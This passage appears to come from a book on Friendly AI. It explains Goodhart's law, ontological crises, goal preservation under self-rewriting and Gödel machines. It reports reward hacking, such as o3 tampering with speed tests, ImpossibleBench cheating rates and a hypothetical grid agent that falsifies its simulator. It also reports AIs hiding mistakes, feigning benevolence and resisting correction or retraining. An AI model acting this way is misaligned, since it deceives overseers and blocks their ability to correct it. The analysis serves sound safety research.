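Even if a team could correctly read the target of an AI weak enough to study, the Friendly AI requirement also covers versions far more capable than the team. The team can't work out in advance what such an AI will do, so they need a way to predict the results of decisions they couldn't have made themselves.

### Predicting the result without the moves

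When Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its programmers couldn't have predicted its exact moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, explains that anyone who could predict them could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But the programmers knew that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of not knowing what a smarter agent will do and being fairly confident of what it will achieve. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he couldn't write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself.

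Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asked what someone predicts when he believes that Kasparov is better at chess than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for either man, because he can only pick the best move he can see. His belief changes only his prediction of who will win.

Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator estimates the probability of every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator therefore assigns the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but he should expect Deep Blue to do much better in the game. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, it has probably found an advantage he missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

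This kind of uncertainty disappears in very simple games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can surprise a good player by playing better. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that the situation isn't strange, because if he sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, he can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. He is right that the reasoning is the same. But he also pointed out that we can predict Kasparov's success from his record of beating other masters. An AI that has just become smarter than its designers has no record at that level, so they would need some other reason to be confident about its goal.

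Greater ability makes an agent more likely to hit its target, whatever the target is. If the designers are slightly wrong about the target, a more capable AI will reach the wrong result more reliably.

### What a guarantee can cover

Designers have to base the safety guarantee on the AI's criterion for choosing actions, as *What I Think, If Not Why* did, because the alternatives are inadequate. A list of forbidden actions would include only those the designers had thought of. If they allowed only actions they had approved in advance, they would lose most of the benefit of the AI's intelligence. They can't guarantee particular outcomes, because these depend on facts about the world that perhaps nobody knows yet.

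For an AI that maximises expected utility, the criterion is to choose, from the set *A* of available actions, the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the AI gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. A guarantee about the criterion fixes *U* and the rule of maximising. It doesn't fix *A* or *P*, which both change as the AI becomes more capable.

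An AI with a good utility function can still do harm because of a false belief. This danger should shrink as the AI learns more, but others grow, because a stronger AI compares more actions, can carry out actions that were previously too hard, and may come to describe the world in terms that its utility function doesn't use. One reader of *What I Think, If Not Why* asked how anyone knows that human goodness "scales". Our idea of what is good might make sense only for beings with roughly our present abilities.

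### When a measure stops tracking what people want

Designers who can't write down exactly what they want have to give the AI a proxy, a measure that usually correlates with it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that correlation tends to break down once people use the measure as a target.

Suppose each action has a true value *V*, but the AI sees only a score *X* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is an error. The value and the error are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because *V* and *E* have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, each accounts for half of it on average:

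E[*V* | *X* = *x*] = *x*/2

An AI that picks the highest-scoring of 100 actions will get a score of about 3.5 on average and a true value of about 1.8. If it searches a million actions, the score will be about 6.9 and the true value about 3.4. More searching still helps, but the score overstates the true value by a growing amount. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to choosing basketball players only by height. The players will be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests.

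The result is very different if large errors are more common. Suppose *V* is still standard normal, but the error follows the heavier-tailed Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom. An action with a score of 3 has an expected true value of about 1, but this falls to about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. A true value near 10 is extremely unlikely, so a score of 10 nearly always comes from a large error, which is unrelated to the action's value. As the AI searches harder, the expected true value of its choice falls back towards 0, the average for an action picked at random.

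The errors in actual scoring systems determine which of these cases is closer to reality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined reward models for language models and found errors consistent with light tails, but they warned that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed errors.

Independent errors can waste an AI's effort, but they don't explain why it would make things worse than before. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how this can happen when designers leave things they care about out of the AI's objective. In its example, a recommendation system's designers want four things: advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers score the system only on revenue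 and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it moves resources towards revenue and engagement, which it is scored on, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. A system too weak to go further would look like a complete success. A stronger system continues because its score keeps rising. If nothing can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.

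Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result. Their proof assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. Under these assumptions, an AI that keeps optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push people's welfare below any level they name, whatever algorithm it uses.

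The model also assumes that the features all compete for the same resources, which is often false. An AI might leave an omitted feature alone because changing it brings no benefit, or might protect it because the proxy depends on it. For example, a website can't earn advertising revenue if its users are all too unhappy to visit. The theorem is therefore most worrying when an AI is powerful enough to replace whatever its proxy currently depends on.

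One remedy in the paper is to make the AI leave the omitted features unchanged, though this is hard for features nobody has listed. Another is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals. In the model, this guarantees improvement only if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might sacrifice a huge amount of one feature for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. A capable AI might also prevent people from revising the objective.

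In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more broadly that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. In their model, the danger comes from competence. A robot with an untrained control program falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

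Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the objective must contain about what its designers want:

information ≥ *D*/*p*

Here *p* is the greatest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures how far the designers' safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Dividing by *p* accounts for the need for alternatives, since the designers don't know which safe outcomes will be achievable.

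If the safety threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Language models train on far more text than that, though only some of it is informative about what people want. The theorem makes safety impractical only if the numbers are much more extreme. Marklund and colleagues think the numbers are that extreme, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the designers might need millions or billions of alternatives.

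However, the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad reveals nothing about the others. An extended version lets the AI generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not at all between groups. With human values, someone who knows that a blackout in Paris would be bad can infer a lot about a blackout in Lyon, and something about a water shortage in either city. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. Until that work is done, the theorem is weak evidence that designers of real systems face an impossible task.

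The paper also proves that, even if the designers supply very little information about what they want, pursuing some proxy weakly enough will improve on the starting point. One way to limit optimisation is to use a quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of actions instead of always taking the top one. If the proxy's average error across the trusted set is at most 0.01 and the agent picks from the best 1 per cent, it will overestimate the value of its choice by at most 0.01/0.01, or 1, on average. Picking from the best 0.1 per cent raises this limit to 10. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that also quantilise, so this restraint might not survive self-improvement.

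### Actions that were previously too hard

An AI that considers more of the same kinds of action may find one with a misleading score. It may also gain the ability to do something entirely different. In another example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are automatic shutdowns triggered by dangerous sensor readings, so the agent raises the shutdown thresholds. It then changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. The reported figures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A much weaker agent would be safe because it couldn't get a change to the software accepted.

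Such a change in behaviour can be sudden. Suppose honest maintenance earns the agent 10 points, while tampering with the simulator earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success expects 5 points from tampering, so it does the maintenance. At 20 per cent it expects 20 points, so it tampers. Its target is the same in both cases, and an observer could not detect the problem from its choices until its chance of success passed 10 per cent.

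If the agent can plan ahead, good behaviour is even less informative. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, because people would otherwise destroy it and so stop it from pursuing its goals.

The grid's designers could add a rule against changing the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually correct a failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Correcting failures one by one would meet only the weaker requirement, which is to have evidence about each version as it appears.

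### When the AI's concepts change

A utility function applies to outcomes as the AI describes them. A more capable AI may find a better way to describe the world, and its utility function may not be defined for the new description. Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains.

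A common example is an AI meant to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and the AI's first model treats atoms as the basic components of matter. The AI then discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model predicts experimental results much better but no longer includes carbon as a basic object, so the utility function refers to something that isn't in the model.

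If the AI looks for the old basic object and finds none, it may treat every outcome as equally worthless, or act only on the small chance that its old physics was right. The sensible response is to translate the goal, for example by counting any atom with six protons as carbon. This seems easy because people already know the answer they want. It is less clear whether a perfect computer simulation of a diamond should count, and an AI might be able to make simulated diamonds with far fewer resources than real ones.

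De Blanc proposed a way to translate goals between simple models with a finite number of states. The method matches the old states to the new ones so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by probability. For example, if a new state corresponds to "diamond" (worth 1) with a probability of 90 per cent and "graphite" (worth 0) with a probability of 10 per cent, it is worth 0.9.

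This gives the AI a definite answer, but a translation can preserve how the model behaves without preserving what the designers cared about. De Blanc suggested studying how people handle the same problem. People once thought living things contained a vital force, and they went on caring about living things after biologists found no such force. Nobody has an exact account of how they managed this or why it seems right.

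The problem is worse for a Friendly AI, because its target has to refer to things like people, consent and happiness, which are much harder to define than carbon. An AI that learned to copy human brains into computers would have to decide whether the copies were people. A wrong answer could lead it to mistreat billions of them, or to replace living people with copies that feel nothing. The text of the utility function might stay the same throughout, so a proof that the AI never changes it would not rule out either mistake.

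### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) called a proposal robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. He suggested testing this by imagining that the AI actually maximised whatever it is optimising for. The recommendation system fails this test because maximising revenue and engagement would completely sacrifice diversity and well-being.

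The test is useful because the designers don't have to predict how the AI would reach the maximum. But they have to know what it is optimising for and be able to imagine the result, which is difficult if the maximum involves concepts they don't have. A proposal can also fail at the maximum and still be safe at every level of ability that anyone reaches. Garrabrant accepted that people might have to rely on systems like this. If they did, he wanted them to recognise the danger and avoid pushing the systems too far. The Friendly AI requirement doesn't allow this compromise.

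Garrabrant also described two other kinds of robustness. A proposal is robust to scaling down if it doesn't depend on the AI being very capable. An AI that chooses actions by predicting what people would approve of might not meet this standard. If its predictions are slightly wrong, and the people it predicts are themselves making predictions, the errors can multiply until it pursues an almost random goal. Extrapolating humanity's wishes could fail in the same way if the AI tried it too early.

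A proposal is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on different parts of the AI being equally capable. If one part suggests plans and another checks them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Some readers thought these two kinds mattered less. One comment on *Robustness to Scale* argued that scaling down is no great concern if tests show that a component's ability is well above the level at which the system would fail. This is reasonable when people know that level and can measure the ability reliably. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a follow-up from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives scaling down more weight than its author did at first.

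### Whether a smarter AI would know what people meant

A common objection to many of these examples is that a superintelligent AI would surely understand that people who want a reliable electricity grid don't want the tests falsified. Richard Loosemore made a similar argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), about an AI that is told to make people happy and forces drugs on everyone. He argued that such an AI would know that nearly everyone objected to its plan and that its makers had meant something else. He thought an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would recognise this as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong.

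The usual reply, which also applies to Hibbard's proposal, is that understanding a goal is different from having it. A tax lawyer may understand what a law was meant to achieve and use that knowledge to find a loophole. The AI's plan would likewise be a mistake by its makers' standards but not by the AI's. In the formula for expected utility, better knowledge of people improves *P*, the AI's predictions, but doesn't change *U*, its utility function.

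This reply works against the claim that intelligence alone is enough, but it is less decisive against Russell's proposal to make the AI's target depend on what it learns about people. Under that design, a more accurate understanding of people would help the AI through an ontological crisis, because it could work out how people would want to extend their concepts. An AI that already understands human intentions may also be easier to train to follow them. But that understanding would be just as useful to an AI that had learned to aim at pleasing whoever grades its answers.

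A language model can recognise what its user wants and still act against it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes several cases. When OpenAI's o3 model had to make programs run faster, it sometimes tampered with how the test measured their speed. After one such task, METR asked o3 ten times whether its approach fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This doesn't show that o3 had a lasting goal of getting high scores.

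### Whether more capable models misbehave more

A more capable model may cheat more often because it is more inclined to cheat or because it is better able to. Comparisons between models don't separate these two causes from each other or from differences in how developers trained the models.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by giving models programming tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or interfering with the tests, so every pass was a sign of cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Strict instructions to stop when the tests looked wrong greatly reduced cheating on short problems, but had less effect on larger ones. The effect of wording suggests that not all the models were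 determined to pass at any cost.

However, Anthropic (2025) reported in *Introducing Claude 4* that its new models were 65 per cent less likely than its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks where this was common. The new models were also more capable, so misbehaviour doesn't have to rise with ability when developers work to reduce it. But Anthropic was reporting on its own products, and the result covers kinds of cheating that the developers already knew how to look for.

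*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the mistakes of more capable models look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The researchers divided errors into bias, where a model goes wrong in the same way each time, and variance, where it goes wrong in different ways. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models were often more consistent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones.

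If this pattern continued, failures in very capable AI might look more like industrial accidents than like a machine skilfully pursuing the wrong target. But the study measured consistency mainly on tasks that models found difficult, and later models may find those tasks easy. The argument about proxies concerns an AI that is good at getting what it aims for. Models come closest to that on easy tasks, where the larger models were more consistent.

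## Why an AI would keep its target when it can rewrite itself

The main reason to expect each version of an AI to pass on its target is that it will use its current goals to choose its successor, and a successor with different goals will usually serve those current goals badly.

### Judging a change by present goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It comes down to five steps:

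1. The robot takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Rewriting its own code is one of those actions, and it affects everything the robot does afterwards.
3. The robot can predict, at least roughly, what a rewritten version of itself would do.
4. It judges this prediction by its present goal.
5. A version with a different goal would play less chess, or play it worse, so the robot rejects the change.

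The fourth step is the crucial one, and it is why Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. *Preference stability*, a reference article on the same argument, uses Gandhi as its example. Gandhi would presumably be glad after taking the pill, but he has to decide whether to take it while he still has his old preferences.

According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist even a harmless-looking change to its goals, such as wanting to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But it would welcome a faster way to search for moves, since that would help it win. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid such improvements. An AI designed to be averse to changing its own code might build a second machine to run the new code.

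He also listed three exceptions. First, an AI whose utility function refers to itself might have to change that function to satisfy it. Second, an AI whose utility function took up a lot of memory might delete parts it never expected to use. Third, in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, an AI might give itself a real desire to retaliate against attackers, even if retaliating would badly harm it, and then show them its code. If the attackers believe the desire is real, they leave the AI alone, which serves its original goals better.

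Omohundro dismissed the first two as unlikely in practice. The third is more serious if several powerful AIs can inspect one another's code, because even an AI with a friendly target could then have a reason to change part of that target.

Omohundro called goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. His argument applies to systems that plan, and it assumes the AI understands itself well enough to predict what a change to itself would do.

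### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the policy it will use from the next step on. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. Alternatively, the agent can choose a new utility function, which then determines its policy. It can make any change at any step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the utility of each later step by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1, so distant steps count for less.

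Everitt and colleagues defined three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever changes it makes.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts what the changed version of itself would do.

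For the realistic agent, the value of an action is

E[*u*₁(now) + γ*u*₁(next step) + γ²*u*₁(the step after) + …]

where *u*₁ is its present utility function and the expectation takes account of the actions its later versions would really choose.

To see the difference, suppose an agent will play two games of chess and gets a utility of 1 for each win and 0 otherwise. During the first game it discovers a bug, borrowed from an example in the paper, that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The new function would take effect in time to score both games. The agent wins 80 per cent of its games when it tries. With the new function, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and we can suppose that it would win only 10 per cent. Ignoring γ for simplicity, the three agents value the options like this:

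| Agent | Keep the old function | Type the command | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function because the new one gives it the maximum score whatever happens. At worst, it might then care only about surviving to keep that score, and could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to go on playing well after the change, so it has no reason to avoid the command and may type it by accident. Only the realistic agent both understands that the change would make it lose more games and minds losing them.

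Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version chooses optimally by the standard of *u*₁ but picks a successor that would do worse after some possible observation. The model gives every observation at least a small probability, so the agent would have done better on average by keeping the original policy. This contradicts the assumption that its choice was optimal. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each later version.

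Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that an agent changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way. Their result is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal agent of this kind, including those that change themselves when they expect no gain.

The theorem means little without its assumptions, and the paper itself calls it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their first utility function. The agent has to maximise expected utility perfectly and know exactly how each change will affect it. The world must also respond only to what the agent does, not to changes in its code, which rules out the attackers in Shulman's exception. The theorem also does not rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened, because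 that would change the information its utility function depends on but leave the function itself untouched.

### Agents that reason imperfectly

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that whether an almost perfect agent almost keeps its goals depends on the kind of imperfection. They used the same model to study agents that choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs, or care too little about the future.

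If the agent chooses slightly worse actions, the damage can grow exponentially. Suppose its choices are always good enough that it expects to lose no more than ε compared with the best option. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) × δ at the start, so the agent might accept a change that causes this loss as long as γ^(*t*−1) × δ is no more than ε. The expected loss at step *t* can therefore be as large as

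ε / γ^(*t*−1)

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most utility there is to lose.

With γ at 0.99, an agent can get at most 100 units of utility. Let ε be 0.01, which is one ten-thousandth of that. The possible loss, measured from the step when it occurs, is about 0.03 at step 101, 1.5 at step 501, and the full 100 by about step 918. An agent with the same small flaw but no ability to rewrite itself would never lose more than 0.01. The self-modifying agent can agree at the start to become useless nine hundred steps later, because that loss, measured from the start, is only about 0.01.

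If the designers care as little about the distant future as the agent does, they lose nothing important. But they may have made the agent discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computing power. In that case, they would care a great deal about step 918, even though the agent doesn't.

The other three imperfections do not get worse over time. An agent that has a slightly wrong utility function but otherwise chooses perfectly will pick successors with the same function. If the function is off by at most 0.001 at each step, the total loss is at most 2 × 0.001/(1 − 0.99), or 0.2 out of 100, however often the agent rewrites itself. This limit holds only if the error is small in every situation the agent might reach. An objective that leaves out something people care about, like the recommendation system's, has no such limit on its error.

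These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues note that a real agent might not do so badly. The results also assume that nobody corrects the agent from outside. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an AI that knew about its flaw would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. In their model, knowing wouldn't necessarily help, because the AI would think about the flaw with the same flawed reasoning.

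### Agents without one clear goal

All this assumes that the agent already has a utility function. Omohundro accepted that designers might leave an AI's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. He expected the AI to work out its goals and write them down, because its later versions would also rewrite themselves and would need to know which goals to preserve.

However, an AI's present behaviour may not determine which goal it should write into its successor. A system that learned to solve mazes with a lamp above every exit may have no settled preference between the exit and the lamp. When it writes an explicit goal, it has to pick one, and there may be no fact about which choice keeps its original target.

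Conflicting goals can give an AI a reason to rewrite them. Suppose an agent cares only about chess on some days and only about checkers on others. On a chess day, it has a reason to delete its interest in checkers, because it would then spend every day on chess, and on a checkers day it has the same reason to delete its interest in chess. The agent may therefore delete whichever goal is inactive on the day it first learns to edit itself.

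Omohundro's remedy was a single utility function that weighs chess against checkers. He argued that a self-improving AI would move towards one because inconsistent preferences waste resources, as they did for the agent that kept trading fruit. That agent has to give up one of its three preferences to stop losing money, but the preferences don't determine which one. So the pressure to become consistent also pushes the agent to change what it wants, without settling what it will want instead. This matters for language models, some of which seem to use different rankings at different times.

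An AI could also have values that are not about outcomes. Suppose a program never lies but is indifferent to how many lies anyone tells, including its future self. It would have no reason to reject a change that made it start lying tomorrow, unless agreeing to the change counted as a lie. The argument for goal preservation applies to agents that care about the consequences of what they become, and a simple rule about what to do now does not make an agent care about those consequences.

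### A steadfast design

If an AI's own reasons for keeping its goals are unreliable, its designers could build some of the stability into its structure. In *Chinese Parent Theorem*, Goertzel (2010) called a system steadfast if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. He used the word to separate the question of whether a system keeps its goals from whether those goals are friendly.

In Goertzel's design, the AI can replace the program that controls its actions, the program that predicts their results, and even the program that searches for better programs. But three parts stay fixed. A goal evaluator outside the AI scores possible futures against its original goals, a tester checks new predictors against records of the past, and a master program uses both to decide which new programs to adopt. The AI's goal also includes keeping this arrangement.

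Goertzel conjectured that such a system is provably steadfast if the goal evaluator works properly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He said he had part of a proof, but he published only the conjecture. He thought that keeping a fixed goal was probably not very hard once designers placed modest limits on self-modification. He thought the hard part was making a goal evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while staying true to the goal's spirit.

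This is close to what Yudkowsky thought in 2004, when he ranked keeping the invariant as the easiest of his three tasks. Fixed parts remove some ways to fail, but the conjecture's two conditions leave a lot to establish. "Nobody" has to include the AI, which may be able to affect the hardware once it can act in the world. The tester also has a weakness, because two predictors that both fit all the records can still make different predictions about the future. If the goal evaluator improves itself in the same way as the AI, it needs an evaluator of its own, which Goertzel called the Chinese grandparent. The series of evaluators has to end with a part that people trust for other reasons.

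### A billion chances to fail

An AI may sincerely want to keep its target and still make mistakes. MIRI's standard was a goal system that survives a billion rewrites. Suppose that each one has a probability *p* of damaging the target, regardless of how the earlier ones went. The probability that the target survives *n* rewrites is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*np*)

If each rewrite has a one in a billion chance of changing the target, the target has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites. Raising this to 99 per cent requires the chance of a change per rewrite to be about one in a hundred billion. If it is one in a million, which would be excellent by the standards of most engineering, the target has practically no chance of surviving that many rewrites.

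Yudkowsky concluded that designers must avoid a separate chance of failure at each rewrite, because an AI that ran such a risk every time would eventually fail. He did not think that avoiding it would make an AI perfectly safe. He had some hope that exact methods might work inside a computer chip, where an AI would begin rewriting itself, because a chip behaves almost deterministically.

A proof checker could help an AI keep its target through many rewrites. Suppose the designers are 99 per cent sure that their checker is correct, and that a correct checker never approves a change that damages the target. If the AI makes only changes that pass, it has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its target through ten rewrites or ten billion. The designers take the 1 per cent risk once instead of at every rewrite. Whether an AI could find the necessary proofs about its successors is a separate problem.

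One objection is that failures in a real system would not be independent. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure but all the failures have the same cause, the target's chance of surviving a billion rewrites is 99.9999999 per cent. At the other extreme, if no two failures can occur in the same history, the chances of failure add up to certainty and the target cannot survive. So we can't judge much from the risk per rewrite unless we also know how the failures are related. But this mostly supports Yudkowsky's advice, since he aimed to replace many separate risks with one that all the rewrites share.

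The risk might also fall as the AI gets better at checking its work. If the first rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of failure and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total risk over an endless series is only 2 per cent. A slower fall also helps. If the risk at the *n*th rewrite is 1 per cent divided by *n*, the target has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving a billion rewrites, although that chance keeps falling towards zero with further rewrites. Nobody knows whether the risk would fall at all, because each version may be better at checking itself but is also more complicated to check.

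Another objection is that a later check could repair the damage. If it catches and corrects 99 per cent of failures, a risk of one in a billion per rewrite falls to one in a hundred billion, which is what 99 per cent survival requires. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that an AI will want to store its data in several places with error detection, and calls the utility function the most precious part of the system. With three copies of the function, one damaged copy is easy to spot and replace.

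Repair works best when some part of the AI still has the old target after an accidental change. Once a whole version has adopted a new target, it judges any correction by its new goals, so the argument for goal preservation works against repair. Copies of the old function don't help if the AI now interprets them differently, as it might after discovering that its basic picture of the world was wrong. The repair therefore has to happen before the changed version is capable enough to prevent it.

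Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, doubted how much anyone could prove about an AI's ethics and proposed estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead. This is sensible for systems that change a few times under supervision, but tests alone couldn't provide the estimate for a billion rewrites with independent risks. By the same calculation as for the self-driving car, it would take about three hundred billion rewrites without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk per rewrite was below one in a hundred billion. The estimate would have to come from understanding how the AI works, which is much closer to a proof.

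### Before an AI can rewrite itself cleanly

An AI may well become able to rewrite its code before it can tell whether the new code keeps the old target. MIRI expected that any AI smart enough to keep its target while rewriting itself would do so, whatever the target. But an intelligence explosion might begin with an AI that is not yet that smart, such as one that improves itself by trying random changes.

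During this period, an AI can want to keep its goals without knowing how. *Preference stability* describes such an agent as unable to identify a self-improvement that would preserve its preferences, although it would choose one if it could. The AI could hold back from improving itself, as Salib expects, but only if it controls the decision and realises how little it understands.

MIRI concluded that a Friendly AI might have to be better at rewriting itself than the least capable AI that could start an intelligence explosion, because its goals must survive each rewrite. Meeting that standard takes time, and a rival project that doesn't care which goals survive can skip the work. Suppose that checking makes each rewrite take a week instead of a day. After ten weeks, the careful project has made ten rewrites and the careless one seventy. MIRI therefore thought that the careful project would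 need some advantage over its competitors, and did not expect ordinary altruism to make up for the delay.

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* considers an AI that is already improving itself while its programmers are still loading, testing and adjusting its motivations. If the AI becomes able to protect its goals before that work is done, it will protect an unfinished version of them.

### Keeping a wrong target

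Omohundro's argument applies equally to a robot whose goal is clean floors and one whose goal is clean camera images. Once the camera robot understands that its makers plan to correct it, it can predict that the corrected version will stop covering the lens. That would be a loss under its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the correction or hide the mistake.

Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of their realistic agent, the only one of their three agents that keeps its goals. In experiments, trained language models have also sometimes acted to keep their current preferences when they expected further training to change them. Designers would like an AI's target to be easy to change until it is right and impossible to change after that, but goal preservation may not begin at that point. It begins when the AI can predict and influence changes to itself,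 which may be before or after anyone has found the mistakes in the target.

Value learning, in which an AI works out what to aim for as it goes along, can suffer from the same problem. Suppose an AI currently values making coffee for its owner, and its designers have programmed it to replace this utility function with another if he turns out to prefer tea. A realistic agent judges the replacement by its current function. It expects the later version to make less coffee, so it would rather remove the part of itself that learns, as Everitt and colleagues describe. For similar reasons, an agent may remove a rule that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because trying them usually lowers its utility in the short run.

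Russell's proposal avoids the coffee problem because learning that the owner prefers tea changes only the AI's beliefs, not its target. The AI therefore has good reason to keep learning and to make sure its successors do too. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it, would need a similar reason to accept corrections to the target itself. But Russell's machine would also preserve its original rules for interpreting what people do. If those rules treat every loss at chess as a wish to lose, the machine may keep making that mistake however much it learns from its owner.

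## Whether an AI can prove that its successor is trustworthy

An AI that wants to keep its target still has to find out whether its successor will have the same target. A correct proof checker would let the AI take one risk for all its rewrites instead of a new risk at each, but only if the AI can find the proofs. Researchers who tried to describe such an AI found a problem in mathematical logic that more computing power doesn't solve.

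### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is worth making. It runs one program to do its task and another to search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The machine may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now gives more expected utility than letting the old code keep searching.

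Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected reward from 100 to 110. The machine would find a rewrite that raises it to 150 if it searched for another hour, but it can't make both changes. The theorem it needs for the first rewrite is then false, so a machine with true axioms never proves it and keeps searching. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine does make is the best available, judged by its axioms and utility function. The machine doesn't need to check separately whether a change would harm its ability to improve later, because that harm would already lower the expected utility. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a collapse of all the higher levels of self-improvement into one.

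The machine will miss some good rewrites, because no procedure can decide in general whether a change is an improvement. It also has trouble with the rewrites that matter most for a long chain of successors, those where the new version will also act on its own proofs. To prove that such a version will earn more reward, the old version must prove that the new one's proofs will lead it to good actions. Schmidhuber's theorem covers what follows once the machine has found such a proof, but doesn't establish whether it can find one.

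### What Gödel and Löb proved

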